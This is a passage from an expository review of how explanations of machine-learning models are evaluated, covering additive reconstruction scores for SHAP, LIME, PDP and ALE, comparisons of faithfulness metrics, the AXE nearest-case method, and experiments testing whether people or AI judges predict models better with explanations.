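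The results were less reassuring with a simpler student. After 4,000 reviews, it agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.1% with LIME's and 77.4% with the cheating ones. Learning to predict highlights apparently helped even when they were meaningless. With 8,000 reviews, LIME's highlights beat the cheating ones, 87.1% to 85.7%. Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on 30 people, but the differences between explanation methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

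*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that the choice of predictor still matters with newer models. An AI judge saw a language model's answer to one question about a passage, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Telling the judge which sentence had most influenced the first answer raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on which model it was predicting. Students trained on such attributions did not show the same gains.

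### A predictor with almost nothing to learn

Selbæk and Hammer object that a capable student can find patterns in the training data that are missing from the explanation, so its score partly reflects its own ability. Their predictor adds up the effects described in the explanation, much as an analyst might do by hand with a set of plots, and learns only one number, an overall level.

The method is simplest for partial dependence plots (PDP). For variable *j*, the height of the curve at value *v* is

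PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *r*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the target model, the sum runs over *n* people in the training data, and *r*ᵢ is everything in person *i*'s record except variable *j*. We subtract each curve's average over the training data, which leaves a centred curve *c*ⱼ that shows how far each value moves the output up or down. The rebuilt predictor is

*g*(*x*) = *a* + *c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + …

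where *a* is set so that the average prediction matches the model's average output. Finally, we compare *g* with the target model on held-out inputs:

R² = 1 − (mean squared gap between *g* and *f*) / (variance of *f*)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always predicting the model's average output scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

An invented lending model scores applicants by income (low or high) and time in their current job (short or long). The four combinations are equally common, and the average score is 50. The average is 30 when income is set to low for everyone and 70 when it is set to high, so the centred income curve is −20 for low income and +20 for high. The centred job curve is −15 for a short time and +15 for a long one.

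| Income | Time in job | Model's score | Rebuilt score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 20 | 50 − 20 − 15 = 15 | +5 |
| Low | Long | 40 | 50 − 20 + 15 = 45 | −5 |
| High | Short | 50 | 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 | −5 |
| High | Long | 90 | 50 + 20 + 15 = 85 | +5 |

The mean squared gap is 25 and the variance of the model's scores is 650, so R² is 1 − 25/650, or 0.96.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) also produce one curve per variable. An analyst divides the variable's range into short intervals, measures how the output changes across each interval for the people in it, and adds up the changes. SHAP gives a separate number for each variable in each decision, so a curve has to be built from those numbers. For income, Selbæk and Hammer sort the training applicants into 20 income bins of about equal size, average the income attributions in each bin, and join the averages with straight lines.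 LIME gives a slope for each variable near each applicant. Selbæk and Hammer multiply the slope by the difference between the applicant's value and the average to get a contribution, then bin the contributions in the same way.

### The best sum of curves

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the variables are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves has the smallest mean squared gap from the model's predictions of any sum of one-variable curves.

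In the lending example, the gaps for high earners are −5 and +5, which average zero. The gaps also average zero for low earners and for people with short or long times in their jobs. Raising the income curve at "high" would shrink one gap and widen the other, making the fit worse overall. When the variables are independent, the gaps at each value always average zero, because averaging over everyone's other variables is then the same as averaging over the people who actually have that value.

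The rest of the model's behaviour is interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. A long time in the job adds 20 points for low earners and 40 for high earners, but a single curve for time in the job can only add 30 for both. So when variables are independent, a low PDP score means that no set of one-variable curves could describe the model well.

SHAP can't improve on this. When the variables are independent, it divides each interaction equally among the variables involved, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describe. In the example, SHAP gives income +22.5 for a high earner who has been in the job a long time and +17.5 for one who has been there a short time. Binning averages these to +20, the same as the partial dependence curve.

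The proof fails when variables are correlated, because the average then includes combinations that hardly anyone has. Consider a second lending model that gives 100 points to applicants with both a high income and a long time in the job, and 20 to everyone else. Suppose 20% of applicants have both and the other 80% have neither. To draw the income curve, we first give everyone a low income, which makes the average score 20. We then give everyone a high income, but 80% still have a short time in the job, so the average rises by only 16 points, to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. The job curve also rises by 16 points, so the rebuilt scores of the two groups differ by 32 points, while the model's differ by 80, and R² is 0.64.

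Multiplying both curves by 2.5 would give a perfect reconstruction. Selbæk and Hammer use this kind of repair as a diagnostic. They refit the predictor with a separate multiplier for each curve and measure how much R² improves on held-out data. Apart from sampling noise, refitting can't help PDP if the variables are independent, so a clear gain suggests that they are dependent. In this example the gain is 0.36.

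SHAP gives the correct scores here without repair. In its interventional version, which Selbæk and Hammer used, each variable gets +32 for applicants with both advantages and −8 for those with neither. Adding both variables' attributions to the average score of 36 gives exactly 100 and 20. SHAP calculates attributions for real applicants and makes them add up to the model's output, so the binned curves retain the combined effect of values that occur together.

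Correlation between variables causes no problem when the model has no interactions, meaning that its output is a sum of one-variable terms. Partial dependence then recovers each term up to a constant. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that interventional SHAP does too, however strongly the variables depend on each other.

### A construction that ignores the attributions

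Selbæk and Hammer warn against a shortcut that uses SHAP to predict a new applicant's score from similar applicants in the training data. The shortcut adds up each neighbour's attributions, averages the sums with more weight on the closest neighbours, and adds the model's average output. They object that the result would be the same however each neighbour's sum was divided among the features.

Suppose the model's average output is 50 and its outputs for two equally close neighbours are 70 and 40. SHAP's attributions always sum to the output minus the average, so they sum to +20 for the first neighbour and −10 for the second. The average of these sums is +5, which gives a prediction of 55, the same as the average of 70 and 40. Replacing the first neighbour's attributions of +15 for income and +5 for job with −980 and +1,000 would not change the prediction, because they still sum to +20.

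The shortcut also looks perfect on the training data, because each applicant there is their own nearest neighbour. The fall in accuracy on new applicants might therefore be mistaken for a fault in SHAP. Averaging LIME's local models in this way is legitimate, because each one can make a prediction for the new applicant that depends on its slopes. However, it scored only 0.463 in Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, compared with 0.540 for LIME's summed curves.

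### Scores on real and synthetic data

Selbæk and Hammer tested the four explanation methods on 13 real datasets, including wine ratings, spam emails and diabetes records, and on nine synthetic designs. They trained random forests, gradient boosting models, neural networks and support vector machines, and repeated each combination on 20 random splits of the data. The table shows the average R² against the target model on the real datasets.

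| Method | Original curves | Curve values shuffled | Original curves, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The shuffled column tests whether the score depends on the explanation. The researchers kept all the heights in each curve but assigned them to the wrong values of the variable, so a low income might get the effect of a high one. Every method then did worse than a constant guess. LIME's score fell least, probably because its curves are flatter and so cause smaller errors when they are wrong.

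SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average, while the difference between PDP and ALE could be due to chance. On the five synthetic designs with independent variables, SHAP scored below PDP every time, as the theorem predicts, though only by 0.005 on average. SHAP's advantage on real data therefore seems to come from correlations among the variables.

In the refitted column, where each curve has its own multiplier, SHAP's lead over PDP shrinks to 0.018. Most of the original lead therefore probably came from the curves' heights rather than their shapes, as in the second lending model. LIME gains even more from refitting, because its fitting method shrinks the slopes of its local models. So a gain from refitting is a sign of correlation only if the method doesn't distort the heights for some other reason.

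On the synthetic data, the gain from refitting for PDP grew with the correlation between variables. It was close to zero when the variables were independent, except that refitted random forests did slightly worse. At a correlation of 0.85, refitting improved R² by 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but by only 7% for gradient boosting and 4% for random forests. A tree's outputs stay within the range it learned, but Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that neural networks and support vector machines give more extreme outputs for combinations of values outside the training data.

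They estimate that leaving the curves unfitted lowers R² by 1–2% at the correlations typical of real data. This looks too optimistic, because the estimate comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3, while refitting on their real datasets raised PDP's average from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. They also dropped one real dataset because PDP failed so badly on one model that the result dominated the averages, and keeping the dataset would have made PDP look worse.

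Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors against the real outcomes. The original models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the SHAP curves and 0.890 for the PDP curves. An additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900. The curves therefore contain most of what an additive model could learn about the task, but for someone who only wants predictions, training the additive model is simpler and slightly more accurate.

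### Testing the tests with damaged explanations

Any metric for explanations ranks them, so researchers can test it on pairs where they know which explanation is worse. Selbæk and Hammer made such pairs by adding random noise to curves, at half, one and two times each curve's variation, and by shuffling the curve values as before. The table shows how often each of six metrics ranked the original above the damaged version on the real datasets. Random ranking would score 0.5.

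| Metric | Mild noise (half) | Strong noise (double) | Values shuffled | Average of all four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
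| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the output changes more when the removed parts of the input were rated more important, did about as well as the new score, and the small difference between them could be chance. In Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tests, faithfulness correlation gave correct explanations less than a perfect score, but it can evidently still rank them above damaged ones.

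The damaged explanation usually scored better on complexity and sparseness. Both measures give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance in a few variables, and noise tends to do this by inflating the importance of some variables at random. The measures may help find explanations that are easy to read, but a better score on either is not evidence that an explanation is true.

Infidelity coped with strong noise but preferred shuffled curves about two times in three. Its formula is

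infidelity = average of (Σ φⱼ*I*ⱼ − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])²

where *I* is a small random change to the input and φⱼ is the attribution for variable *j*. Selbæk and Hammer think the metric mostly responds to the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. The formula may also be testing a claim that the curves never made. It multiplies each attribution by the change in the variable, as if the attribution were a slope. But "a high income adds 20 points" is a statement about the distance from the average, and it does not imply that each further unit of income adds 20 more.

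Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such metrics differ because each tests a different interpretation of what the explanation claims. They prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order to either sufficiency or comprehensiveness, two other common metrics, and that those two can also contradict each other. Sufficiency measures how well the output holds up when only the variables named in the explanation remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those variables are removed. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, LIME ranked first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness but was among the least helpful methods for most of the students. A tester therefore has to decide what the explanation claims before choosing a metric.

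Max-sensitivity did well in the table because it penalises explanations that change a lot when the input changes slightly, and both noise and shuffling make curves jagged. A perfectly flat curve would pass even for a variable with a large effect, so the measure's success here has little to do with whether an explanation is true. Noise and shuffling are also crude forms of damage. A harder and more realistic test would attribute the effect of a variable the model uses to another variable correlated with it, since this is the kind of error that misleads lenders and regulators.

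### Predicting from the nearest cases

A different kind of predictor uses only the names of the variables that an explanation rates as most important. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe one such predictor, AXE, in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. For each decision, AXE finds the cases in the data that are most similar on the top few variables alone. It then predicts the model's decision from the decisions in those cases. The score is the share of correct predictions.

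Their illustration has four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that predicts "yes" when the first coordinate is positive. If an explanation names the first coordinate, a point near (2, 2) has neighbours from the two clusters on the right. The model predicts "yes" for all of them, so AXE gives the explanation a score near 1. If the explanation names the second coordinate, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters. The model predicts "no" for half of them, so the score is about 0.5.

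AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, which protects it from a known trick. Someone can build a model that decides by race for real people but uses a harmless variable for the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that the explanation lists the harmless variable instead of race. Rawal and colleagues reproduced this attack in ten variations on credit and criminal justice data. AXE scored the correct explanation between 0.955 and 1.000 and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765, so it ranked the correct explanation highest in all ten. Two older metrics alter important or unimportant variables and measure the change in output. One failed in three of the ten variations and the other in seven.

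These results complicate the advice to test causes by intervening. The attacked models respond to the harmless variable on artificial inputs, so an intervention that produces such inputs would seem to confirm the false explanation. The tester has to change real records in such a way that the model still treats them as real.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply AXE to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently, in a follow-up titled *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They report the same ten comparisons, so the paper offers a new interpretation but no new evidence. They argue that a good metric should favour different explanations for models that work differently, even if their predictions are similar.

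AXE can do this only where the models' outputs differ, because it uses only the inputs, the outputs and the explanation. If one lender's model uses income and another's uses postcode, but both make the same decisions on every applicant in the data, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both. The attack experiments didn't test this case, because all the models in them used the protected variable for real people. They tested whether AXE could reject a false explanation, which is a valuable but different ability.

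### Good scores and false causes

SHAP's average of 0.798 is consistent with the impossibility theorem, under which SHAP is no better than guessing in the worst case. The theorem covers predicting the effect of a change to an input from the attributions for that input alone, while a rebuilt predictor uses attributions from inputs across the whole range. Models A and B, two of the invented models used earlier to explain the theorem, share an attribution of +20 for income band 3. But their attributions for all five bands are −30, +10, +20, +30, −30 for A and −30, +30, +20, +10, −30 for B, and adding the average score of 30 to each recovers every score exactly.

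An explanation with a high R² can also give individuals bad advice. Even at 0.8, the typical error is about 0.45 standard deviations of the model's output, which is easily enough to get the direction of a small change wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* reports experiments on neural networks trained on real data, in which SHAP values were close to random guessing at predicting whether a modest increase in one variable would raise the output.

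A good score also doesn't prove that an explanation names the right cause. In the example of the copied measurement, both versions of SHAP rebuild the model's outputs perfectly, although one of them gives half the credit to an entry that the model ignores. Selbæk and Hammer found something similar on real data when they compared interventional SHAP with a conditional variant for tree-based models. The two estimate different quantities, but their R² differed by only 0.0004. The researchers take this as reassurance that their ranking doesn't depend on a software setting. It also means that they couldn't use the score to determine which variant describes how the model uses its variables.

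In another control, they drew curves without using any explanation, by averaging the model's outputs in each bin of each variable. Such a curve shows only which outputs tend to occur with which values, so it can rise with a variable that the model ignores. After refitting, these curves scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP and 0.823 for SHAP. The explanations scored higher, but association alone was enough to reach about 95% of SHAP's score.

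Correlated variables also make it risky to apply one model's explanation to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the variable with the highest SHAP importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. If the old and new models agree on most cases, curves from the old model may predict the new model's outputs well while attributing them to the wrong variable.

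A false explanation can score well, as when income is used to explain the decisions of the lender that looks only at postcode. If the lender approves half of its applicants and we code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the variance is 0.25. The income explanation gets ten of 100 decisions wrong, so its mean squared error is 0.1 and its R² is 0.6, which is higher than LIME's average on the real datasets. Shuffling the incomes among the applicants would lower the explanation's R² to −1. Selbæk and Hammer's held-out data, the neighbours in AXE and the test reviews in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments all kept the correlations of the original data, so none of these tests could have caught this kind of error as reliably as shuffling would.

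## Experiments in which people use the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer designed their predictor to add as little as possible to the explanation. People who read explanations bring their own knowledge and expectations, which can make a false explanation seem helpful. They may feel that they understand a model, and follow its advice more readily, without predicting its behavior any better. Experimenters therefore have to measure people's predictions as well as ask for their opinions.

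In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the target model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the model's output for it, and predicts the output for a changed version of the input. The counterfactual test can be much better at exposing a false cause, such as income in the postcode lender example.

Both tests need a comparison with predictions made without the explanation, because people can guess some outputs anyway. If they are right 70% of the time without it and 75% with it, the uplift is five percentage points. The explanation also must not reveal the answer, as in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. A LIME explanation would reveal it in a forward test, because it includes an estimate of the output.

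### Students predicting two classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

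- LIME listed five words or variables with their weights.
- Anchors gave a rule under which the output would probably stay the same.
- The decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would reverse the output.
- The prototype method used its own classifier, which compares inputs with stored examples, and showed the closest example.
- A composite combined all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and then a round with them. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so students could not succeed by giving the correct label.

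The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The two middle columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
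| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on income records and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test are statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of almost nine points. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The students may also have improved through practice, since the round with explanations always came second, but practice can't have helped much because several of the changes are close to zero or negative.

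In one example of how explanations failed, the model rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only seven of the 13 predictions students made after seeing an explanation were correct. The Anchors rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered sentence. LIME listed all three replaced words but gave them tiny weights, so its explanation did not suggest that replacing them would reverse the output.

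Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On income records, the composite had an average rating of 5.1, second to LIME's 5.4, but it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. They then checked whether students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated more highly. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. A modest link is still possible, but no one could have identified the helpful explanations from the ratings alone.

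### Heat maps of wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the practice problem by giving each person only one kind of explanation. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and had about 30 per group after removing careless participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that depended only on the image, not on the classifier. The second group tested whether having any map makes people pay more attention.

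The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the researchers chose images so that half of its outputs were wrong. The table shows people's average prediction accuracy over the three rounds.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
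|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant gains on huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant gains on leaves. No method helped with foxes. Saliency was the least useful method on huskies and wolves but one of the two best on leaves, so a single test could easily have led researchers to the wrong general conclusion about it.

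Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail when people need to know what the classifier detected in a region, not only which region it used. For example, a map that highlights snow explains almost everything about the husky classifier's mistake, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour made the difference. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the study had only three tasks, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

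They also scored each method on a common faithfulness metric, based on how far the model's output falls without the highest-rated pixels. Some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful to people. This doesn't prove that being true makes an explanation less useful. The metric may measure faithfulness poorly, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tests on decision trees suggest, or people may be unable to read a correct but cluttered map.

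The maps unrelated to the classifier lowered people's accuracy on two tasks, and Colin and colleagues infer that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is thin, because accuracy fell by only three or four points on those tasks, and on the leaves task people did slightly better with these maps than without any.

### A true explanation on the screen

When an explanation doesn't help people, it may be false, or it may be true but hard to use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, removed the first possibility by showing people the model itself. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, they used simple formulas that estimate the price of a New York apartment. The simplest one was

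price = $350,000 × *bathrooms* + $1,000 × *square feet* − $260,000

Some people saw this formula with each estimate, while others saw only the estimate. Two other groups had a model with eight variables, which one group could see and the other could not. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded estimates, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model. Participants first guessed what the model would estimate, then saw its estimate, and finally gave their own.

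People who saw the two-variable formula predicted the model's outputs best. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups, judging from the reported test statistic. People who saw the eight-variable formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula. Their explanation was complete and true, but apparently too long to use.

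In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula also stayed closer to an inflated estimate than people who couldn't, even though they could have spotted the problem from the formula. The estimate was for a test apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The simplest formula gives $1,516,000 for this apartment but would give $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so the model was adding $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone would want. The difference between the groups was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, but a second experiment with lower prices found it again.

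In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth it returned, except among people who also saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. The difference probably arose because people who were busy with the formula's figures overlooked the strange apartment. So even when an explanation is true, someone who can predict the model's output may not notice when that output is wrong.

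### Explanations that persuade

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when she gave no reason and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she said only that she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first, 93% still agreed.

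Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations and ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed her details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations that included calories, nutritional values and the system's level of certainty.

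| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The app was a mock-up with no algorithm for anyone to understand, and even the full explanations described calculations that never took place. The groups are very small, and a difference as large as 0 against 4 in the choice of salad would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The answers about trust and understanding differ more clearly, and they suggest that whether people say they understand a system may mostly depend on whether someone has offered them an explanation.

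Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense in human terms, regardless of how accurate it was. A developer who wants people to trust a classifier therefore has a reason to prefer explanations that look sensible, even if the classifier really uses strange cues.

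An explanation that merely persuades people can look like real help when the AI is better at the task than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's advice and explanations 75%. In such a task, even a false explanation will improve people's accuracy if it makes them accept more of the advice. The other earlier studies in the paper's comparison also used an AI that did better alone than with a person.

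Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone who received the AI's recommendation also saw its confidence, and some saw an explanation. For reviews, some explanations used LIME to highlight the words that led to the recommendation. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

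The average combines two opposite effects on beer reviews and LSAT questions, where an explanation of the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews, so a gain of one point on those would roughly cancel a loss of five points on the rest. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes there obvious and learned to rely on it less.

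The LSAT explanations were short arguments that one of the researchers, not the AI, wrote for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. People saw the AI's choice with the argument for it. These arguments were false as accounts of the AI's reasoning. In one version, whenever the AI was unsure, people also saw an argument for its second choice. Of these people, 63% found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate. In a similar comparison on beer reviews, the figures were 70% and 57%, again with no significant gain in accuracy.

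### Mistaking the model for the world

An explanation can be true of a model and still leave people with false beliefs about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, such as an advanced degree, an office plant or a penthouse apartment. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received the same information plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

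Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on each factor, for example by buying a plant. In the first experiment, with 93 people, the group with explanations gave higher ratings than both other groups. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in ratings. People in the second and third groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The explanations changed what people recommended, apparently without changing how informative they thought the factors were.

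A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations rather than the causes of a higher salary. The warning removed the effect of the explanations, lowering ratings to the level of people who had seen only the AI's prediction. Those ratings were still higher than the ratings of people who had not heard about the AI.

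Willingness to recommend something only indirectly measures what a person believes about causes. The story also said participants had found the AI while looking for ways to help Tom, so they could reasonably have assumed its explanations were meant as advice. But people who have been refused a loan are in much the same position when they read the lender's reasons as advice.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

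Most of these studies used small classifiers or simple formulas, but today people often read explanations that a language model has written in fluent prose. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones. The researchers had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple maths problems. They then removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning from the original, the removed one counted as a cause. The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance variation could not produce the difference.

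Eighty graduates each answered 50 questions about which of four marked sentences had influenced a later one. Only one of the four had, and each question showed how the later sentence would change without it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their background in AI or level of education made no clear difference. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

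In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The question was which earlier sentence caused the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan what to find first. An obvious but incorrect candidate was the earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions 60 metres.

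This example also suggests that the test is harsher than it looks. The original question gives the length of each sprint, so even a model that had used the restatement can still get the length from the question once the restatement is removed. A remark such as "let me break this down" may influence which sentence comes next without affecting the final answer. Levy and colleagues show that readers can't reliably reconstruct how a model gets from one sentence to the next, but this doesn't tell us whether readers can predict the model's answers to new questions.

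### The case for and against testing with people

The best argument for human tests is that people have to be able to use an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer's method would give the eight-variable price formula a perfect score, since it is a sum of one-variable terms, but people predicted the model's output less accurately when they could see the formula. People can also be reassured by an empty reason or mistake a statement about a model for career advice. Tests with a mathematical predictor would not reveal these effects, so finding them requires tests on people.

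Experiments with people are much less suitable for deciding whether an explanation is true. People may predict well because they already know the subject, or badly because they can't remember what they read. Some of the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. So a low score could mean that the explanation was false, confusing or forgotten.

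Experimenters can limit the influence of prior knowledge. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses both people and AI judges, asks participants to predict the model's answer rather than the answer they think is correct. Hase and Bansal's method of making half the outputs wrong is stricter, but that error rate is unusual, because their classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on ordinary inputs. A person who knew the subject could normally predict most outputs without any explanation.

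Small samples are a more persistent problem. If an explanation raises accuracy from 65% to 70%, an experiment with separate groups and independent answers needs roughly 1,400 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 answers for each method on each dataset. They tested the same people twice, which makes their comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups, but they could still easily have missed a five-point gain. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so larger experiments are affordable with laypeople, but doctors and judges are harder to recruit.

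Experimenters need to choose the comparison group as carefully as its size. Eiband and colleagues recommend including people who receive an empty explanation, because otherwise the effect of being given any explanation can be mistaken for the effect of what it says. To test whether an explanation's truth helps, experimenters would also need to give one group a true explanation and another a false one that is equally long and believable. Zhong and colleagues used nearly this design, but had an AI make the predictions instead of people.

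## Predicting a language model from its own explanation

AI predictors cost far less than people and don't forget what they have read, so experimenters can ask them thousands of questions. They can also use explanations written in ordinary prose, which Selbæk and Hammer's method can't turn into a formula. But prose can help a predictor for reasons unrelated to its truth. It may give away the answer, supply facts about the subject, or sound confident. Since 2020, researchers have tried several versions of the test to remove or measure these effects.

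### Explanations that give away the answer

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied small language models that answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a short explanation of each answer. At the time, researchers usually scored such explanations by their similarity to human-written ones, which measures plausibility. If the right answer is A and the model picks B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human one and score well, even though it makes no sense as a reason for B.

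Hase and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the first one's answers and measured how much the explanations helped. They had to account for leakage, where the predictor can work out the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. For a question about the effects of running a marathon, one explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and one of the answer options was "exhaustion". Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and by the predictor's estimate, about 85% of human explanations leaked in one dataset and 97% in the other.

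To stop these cases from dominating the result, Hase and colleagues calculated the uplift separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, then averaged the two:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (*uplift with leaking explanations* + *uplift with the others*)

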